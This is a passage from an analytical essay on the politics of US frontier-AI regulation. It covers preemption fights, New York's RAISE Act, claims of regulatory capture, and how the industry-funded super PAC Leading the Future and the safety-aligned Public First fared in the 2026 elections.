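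Its supporters tried again in December 2025, when President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In 2026 the White House released a legislative framework that Mowshowitz, in *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, called largely an attempt to kill SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act without replacing them. The Great American AI Act, a later bill in Congress, does offer a replacement. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judges it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thinks its sweeping preemption would make it harmful on balance as written. Weinberg notes in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* that the preemption would last three years instead of ten. The bill offers states a better trade than the proposal the Senate rejected, because they would get some federal rules in exchange for their own.

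### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It required them to write and follow a safety plan and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

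Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. Like the California law, the amended act applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in revenue that have trained a model with over 10^26 operations. They must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. A new state office will oversee them. The amendments also removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and set the maximum fines at $1 million and $3 million.

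Eth praised Hochul for resisting Andreessen. She did sign a law that his side opposed, after the super PAC his firm backs had already made Alex Bores, the act's sponsor in the Assembly, its first target. But she resisted pressure to weaken the bill less than pressure to reject it. The law omits the release ban, the original bill's most demanding provision, so opponents got much of what they wanted.

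The threshold of 10^26 operations may weaken the act further. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer operations than that. A single model above the threshold brings a company under the law, but duties that apply model by model could leave out much of what the company releases. If legislators set the threshold in the wrong place, the mistake favours large developers, though not in the way Sacks feared.

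### Who lobbied for which rules

If strict rules protect incumbents, the biggest developers should lobby for them and investors in start-ups should lobby against them. The investors have lobbied against them, but OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047. Anthropic is the exception among the big developers, and it might gain from rules that match what it already does. But OpenAI and Google had also published safety frameworks before SB 53 required them, so the law gave Anthropic little advantage over its main rivals.

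The record fits another kind of capture better, in which companies keep rules weak. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines capture as industry co-opting regulation to "prioritize private over public welfare", which a company can do by blocking a law as well as by writing one. In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Yew and Judge argue that companies use even their safety techniques to influence the law and ward off oversight. Ó hÉigeartaigh made a related point about Sacks's own camp, joking that associates of the investor Peter Thiel and executives from a16z and Scale AI held the key AI posts in government and used them to lecture others about capture.

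Amodei's proposal to let the government block dangerous models is a harder test for Anthropic than SB 53 was. If the company wants to keep competitors out, it can be expected to push for a low threshold and tight limits on open models once Congress starts drafting such a law, but Amodei has promised the opposite on both.

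## Whether industry super PACs can block AI regulation

The AI industry has built a large fund to reward and punish, in elections, the members of Congress who would vote on Amodei's proposal. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors. Three weeks later, Eth warned that the network could give the industry something close to a veto over AI laws.

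### The case for a single national law

Leading the Future wants Congress to pass one national AI law that overrides state laws. It promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz*. Its leaders are Josh Vlasto, a former adviser to Democratic senator Chuck Schumer, and Zac Moffatt, a Republican consultant. They said that "a vast force" wanted to slow AI and keep American workers from benefiting from it.

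Vlasto expects AI to create jobs and improve healthcare and education. He told Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, that someone will control that transition, and asked whether people would prefer the United States or China. He also told CNBC that lawmakers should act urgently because the technology is young but people are adopting it quickly.

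The urgency is reasonable, since fifty sets of rules get harder to replace once companies have adapted to them. But a strict national law would end the patchwork as well as a lax one would. Similarly, the comparison with China is a reason to want America to lead, but it doesn't show that any particular safety rule would make America lose that lead. Vlasto later said the national framework should have "strong and smart guardrails", according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, but that phrase doesn't specify what they would be. What the network opposes is clearer from its choice of Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, as its first target.

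### Eth's forecast

In a thread on 16 September 2025, Eth argued that Leading the Future was copying Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Fairshake raised $260 million for the 2024 elections, according to the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, while the property industry's group, usually the largest of its kind, raised $20 million. Fairshake spent $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio and $10 million against Katie Porter, a Senate candidate in California. Both lost, as Piper (2026) recounts in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*.

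Besides a strategy, the two networks shared a major funder, Andreessen Horowitz, and a spokesman, Vlasto. Eth expected the new network to benefit from the old one's experience as well as its reputation.

Fairshake's adverts attacked candidates on whatever would hurt them most and didn't mention cryptocurrency, which few voters cared about. The adverts against Porter accused her of mistreating her staff. Voters therefore never had to agree with the industry, or even know it was involved.

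Politicians did know, and Eth thought this mattered more than the seats themselves. He wrote that members of Congress who had been hostile to cryptocurrency became much quieter after 2024, although Fairshake had attacked only a few candidates. Party leaders also had reason to avoid offending the industry, because they wanted its money for close races. They could stop a bill from reaching a vote, so a few brave supporters of AI regulation would not be enough to pass one.

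Eth concluded that "unless something changes", the AI industry would gain similar dominance. He expected some negotiation at the margins, but thought the industry might have an effective veto over almost all AI legislation and that most elected officials would be nervous about criticising it.

Polls showed that most voters wanted more regulation, so the forecast depended on salience, or how much an issue changes people's votes. In a hypothetical district of 300,000 voters, suppose a super PAC's adverts can move 2,000 votes. If AI changes 0.2% of votes, a candidate who supports popular AI rules gains at most 600 votes and loses 2,000, so the donors prevail. If AI changes 2% of votes, the candidate can gain 6,000, and the voters prevail. The gains and losses are equal at about 0.67%, even if 80% of voters tell pollsters they want regulation.

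Campaign spending has more effect in primaries, where fewer people vote. If the same adverts moved 2,000 votes in a primary with 60,000 voters, the issue of AI would have to change more than 3.3% of votes to outweigh them. Eth described AI as a low-salience issue "at least for now", so his forecast could fail if voters started to care more about it.

### Doubts about the cryptocurrency precedent

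Some commenters on a repost of the thread doubted that Fairshake's money had done so much. One recalled studies that found campaign spending had surprisingly little effect, and asked why other industries didn't spend $100 million if it bought so much influence. Alexander has wondered about this for years without finding a good answer. He points out that Americans spent $12 billion on almonds in 2018, more than twice what they spent on that year's elections.

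Eth's argument can hold for a while even if the adverts are weak, because it depends more on frightening politicians than on persuading voters. But politicians need a reason to be afraid, and Fairshake's two famous victories are ambiguous evidence that its spending works. Brown was a Democrat in a state that Donald Trump carried by about 11 points, and Alexander accepts that Porter might have lost anyway.

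Another commenter thought that Fairshake had succeeded through skill and connections rather than money. This made Leading the Future more worrying, since some of the same people were running it. But the threat would shrink if they were less skilful the second time, and a later commenter thought they had been. A third expected AI to become so frightening that no amount of money could stop legislators from regulating it.

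Fairshake's results in November 2026 support the doubters. Its spokesman said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, but White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites and only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of the super PAC's $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. The cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won.

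Brown lost in a good year for Republicans and won in a very good year for Democrats, and the industry spent heavily against him both times. The simplest explanation is that the national mood mattered more than the adverts. If so, Eth described Fairshake's reputation accurately, but Fairshake had less power over elections than that reputation suggested.

### Public First

In late 2025, Eth revised his forecast in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*. Former members of Congress from both parties had announced a rival network, Public First, which planned to spend $50–100 million on the 2026 elections to support candidates who favoured AI safeguards. Eth now thought that the two networks together might even strengthen the case for regulation.

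He gave six reasons, three of which concerned money and strategy. The first advert introducing a candidate has more effect than the fiftieth, so a smaller network gets more for each dollar. Leading the Future would also have to use some of its influence on other fights, such as those over data centres. And politicians had always known that the industry could spend heavily, but a well-funded opponent would surprise them.

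The other three concerned opinion. Voters wanted regulation, and Eth thought that most politicians privately agreed with them. With large donors on both sides, a politician could follow the voters without facing the industry's money alone. A public fight between two super PACs would also make AI more salient, whichever side started it. In the invented district, the fight might raise the share of votes that AI changes from 0.2% towards 2%.

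The salience argument is the strongest of these because Leading the Future could not easily avoid this problem. Any visible effort to make AI regulation dangerous for politicians would also remind voters that they wanted regulation. The argument about diminishing returns is weaker because diminishing returns help only the side that spends less. Eth went on to suggest that Public First match Leading the Future dollar for dollar, which would remove that advantage.

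Much of Public First's support came from Anthropic. According to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), the company gave $40 million to Public First Action, the network's non-profit arm, and Amodei personally gave $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the non-profit millions on condition that it not spend the money on elections. Even with that condition, the donation can free up the non-profit's other funds for campaigns.

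### Brockman's gift to Trump's super PAC

Brockman also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the super PAC that supports President Trump. That was about a quarter of the $102 million it raised in the second half of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI's Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026). His largest previous political donation was $5,400, to Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. Attack of the Fanboy, citing WIRED, reports that Brockman said his giving was about AI policy rather than party.

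When the gift became public in January 2026, Eth suggested that it might be connected to preemption. This is speculation, but the timing fits, since Brockman and his wife gave the money in September and Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in December. However, Vance had argued for preemption the previous spring, so the idea didn't originate with the $25 million gift. The gift may have bought Brockman a hearing, or rewarded a policy he already liked. Either would differ from Fairshake's method, which relied on fear.

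### The race in New York's 12th district

Leading the Future tested its threat on Bores, who was running for Congress in a Manhattan seat that nearly always elects a Democrat. In November 2025 it said it would spend "millions" against him, and three weeks later it raised the figure to at least $10 million, as Bores (2026) recalled in The Nation. Vlasto told Weigel that Bores was serving the effective altruism movement.

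The campaign soon departed from Fairshake's method. Its first advert attacked Bores for supporting AI regulation, according to the news site NOTUS. This was a strange choice for a network that was supposed to avoid its own issue, and it told Democratic voters about a position that many of them shared. According to *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, an appeal by his supporters on the Effective Altruism Forum, later adverts accused him of secretly working for the AI industry, and the network mailed voters grievances from tech Twitter and paid to test phrases such as "effective accelerationism" on Upper East Side Democrats.

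Bores used the attacks in his campaign. In late 2025, Eth saw this as an early sign that the network's money was becoming "a little toxic". Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that supports AI regulation, later told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future intervened.

Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, and safety groups spent about $19 million for him, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Estimates of Public First's share range from $12 million to $15 million. Despite this support, Bores came second in the primary on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted a moratorium on new data centres. In his victory speech, he told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them.

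Both sides could claim some success. Brad Carson, who helps lead Public First, called the result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because it showed how much money the safety movement could raise. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, replied that "you only need to spin when you don't succeed". Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* quotes both men. Leading the Future barely celebrated, and a person familiar with its strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser about to join OpenAI, suggested that the group might have done better to back Bores.

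The result is weak evidence about either network's power. Lasher was the favorite from the start, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million to support him. Bores's rise could have come from a backlash against the attacks, from $19 million of advertising supporting him, or from both. Weigel reported in November that the attacks were already helping Bores before most of that money arrived, so the backlash was probably real. But nobody knows how Bores would have done if neither network had spent money on the race.

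Eth's forecast depends more on how the race affected other politicians than on who won. Those watching would have seen that supporting AI regulation could attract $8 million in hostile adverts and more than twice as much in friendly ones. That would hardly deter them, though Public First could not afford to spend $19 million on every legislator the industry might attack.

### The wider record

In July 2026 CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, while two had yet to face theirs. White criticises this kind of record in Fairshake's case, because a network can win often by choosing candidates who were already likely to win. Public First had a similar record, with Bores its only defeat.

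Moffatt nevertheless described his network as the underdog, telling Politico Magazine "I would argue we're the David in this situation" and citing the many non-profits, media outlets and donors on the other side. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, mocked the idea of a $100 million underdog. On campaign spending alone, Moffatt had a point. By Gage's count, super PACs that wanted lighter regulation spent $27.9 million in the 2026 elections, while those that wanted stricter rules spent $44.4 million. But if its opponents can outspend the network, politicians have less reason to fear it.

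The day before the New York primary, Piper argued that the plan had been wrong from the beginning. Fairshake's method worked because most voters ignored cryptocurrency, Piper said, but Americans were starting to care intensely about AI. Piper therefore saw Leading the Future as "a bet against AI's own importance" by people building the technology. The argument identifies a real tension in accelerationism, because investors who say that AI will transform every job can't easily expect workers to ignore it.

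But Piper may have been early about the votes. Blue Rose Research found that AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked only 29th of 39. In the hypothetical district, a fast rise from 0.2% could still leave AI well short of the 0.67% at which voters outweigh donors.

### The November 2026 midterms

Leading the Future became cautious after New York. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline", as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Gage counts two more competitive races the network entered, for House seats in Montana and North Carolina, and its candidates lost both.

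Public First's results show that AI had little to do with who won. The Democrats it backed won and most of the Republicans it backed lost, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. In Florida's 25th district, where the two networks backed opposing candidates, the industry backed the Democrat, and he won.

In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, but a loyal Democrat who dislikes data centres would probably have voted for the Democrat anyway. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Voters did go against data centres in 40 of 41 local measures, where they could express a view on the subject without giving up anything else they wanted from a candidate. Those votes were more about buildings, electricity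 and water than about the safety of advanced models.

Eth's original forecast was wrong about candidates' fear of the industry. They criticised it freely, and some Democrats mentioned AI in their victory speeches. But he had made the forecast on the condition that nothing changed, and Public First was a large change, so he may still have been right about what would have happened without it. His revised view was more accurate, though the Democratic wave helped it in ways he had not predicted.

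Hashim now thinks a strong law on frontier AI is much more likely and expects Congress to pass one in early 2027. On election night, Democrats seemed likely to hold up to 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. With 56 senators, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. They would also need Trump's signature, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. The industry failed to frighten Congress, but it could still block a law by persuading Trump to veto it, and Brockman gave $25 million to Trump's super PAC.

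### Whether the same criticism applies to safety money

Eth objected to Leading the Future because it used money to make politicians ignore what voters wanted. Public First also relies on a few rich donors, and its largest known backer is a company the laws would regulate. Eth answers that Public First would have a "social mandate" to match its rival, since Leading the Future started the contest and opposes what the public wants.

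This distinction is reasonable when voters have a clear view, because money that pushes politicians towards their constituents' position does less harm to democracy than money that pushes them away from it. But legislators can't tell which bill to support from a general wish for regulation, so donors can push for the bills they prefer.

The fight over the Great American AI Act, which offered federal safety rules in exchange for preemption, shows the problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected to Public First, ran adverts against Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors. Leicht writes in *The Flood* that the adverts ignored the bill's safety provisions and linked preemption to murders and school shootings. One ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children. There were good reasons to oppose the bill, but politicians learn much the same lesson from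 adverts like these as they did from Fairshake's, which is that if they cross the donors, they should expect to be attacked on whatever subject hurts them most.

Leicht also thinks that safety money can backfire, because large donations to a few organisations prompt opponents to spend against them, and the resulting fights make candidates reluctant to talk about AI. Eth, by contrast, had expected a visible contest to push politicians towards the voters. The Democrats' victory speeches support Eth's view, although politicians who have just won a landslide are unlikely to be the most afraid. Leicht would prefer many separate groups with different politics, so that a legislator who rejects one group's favourite bill can still find support from another.
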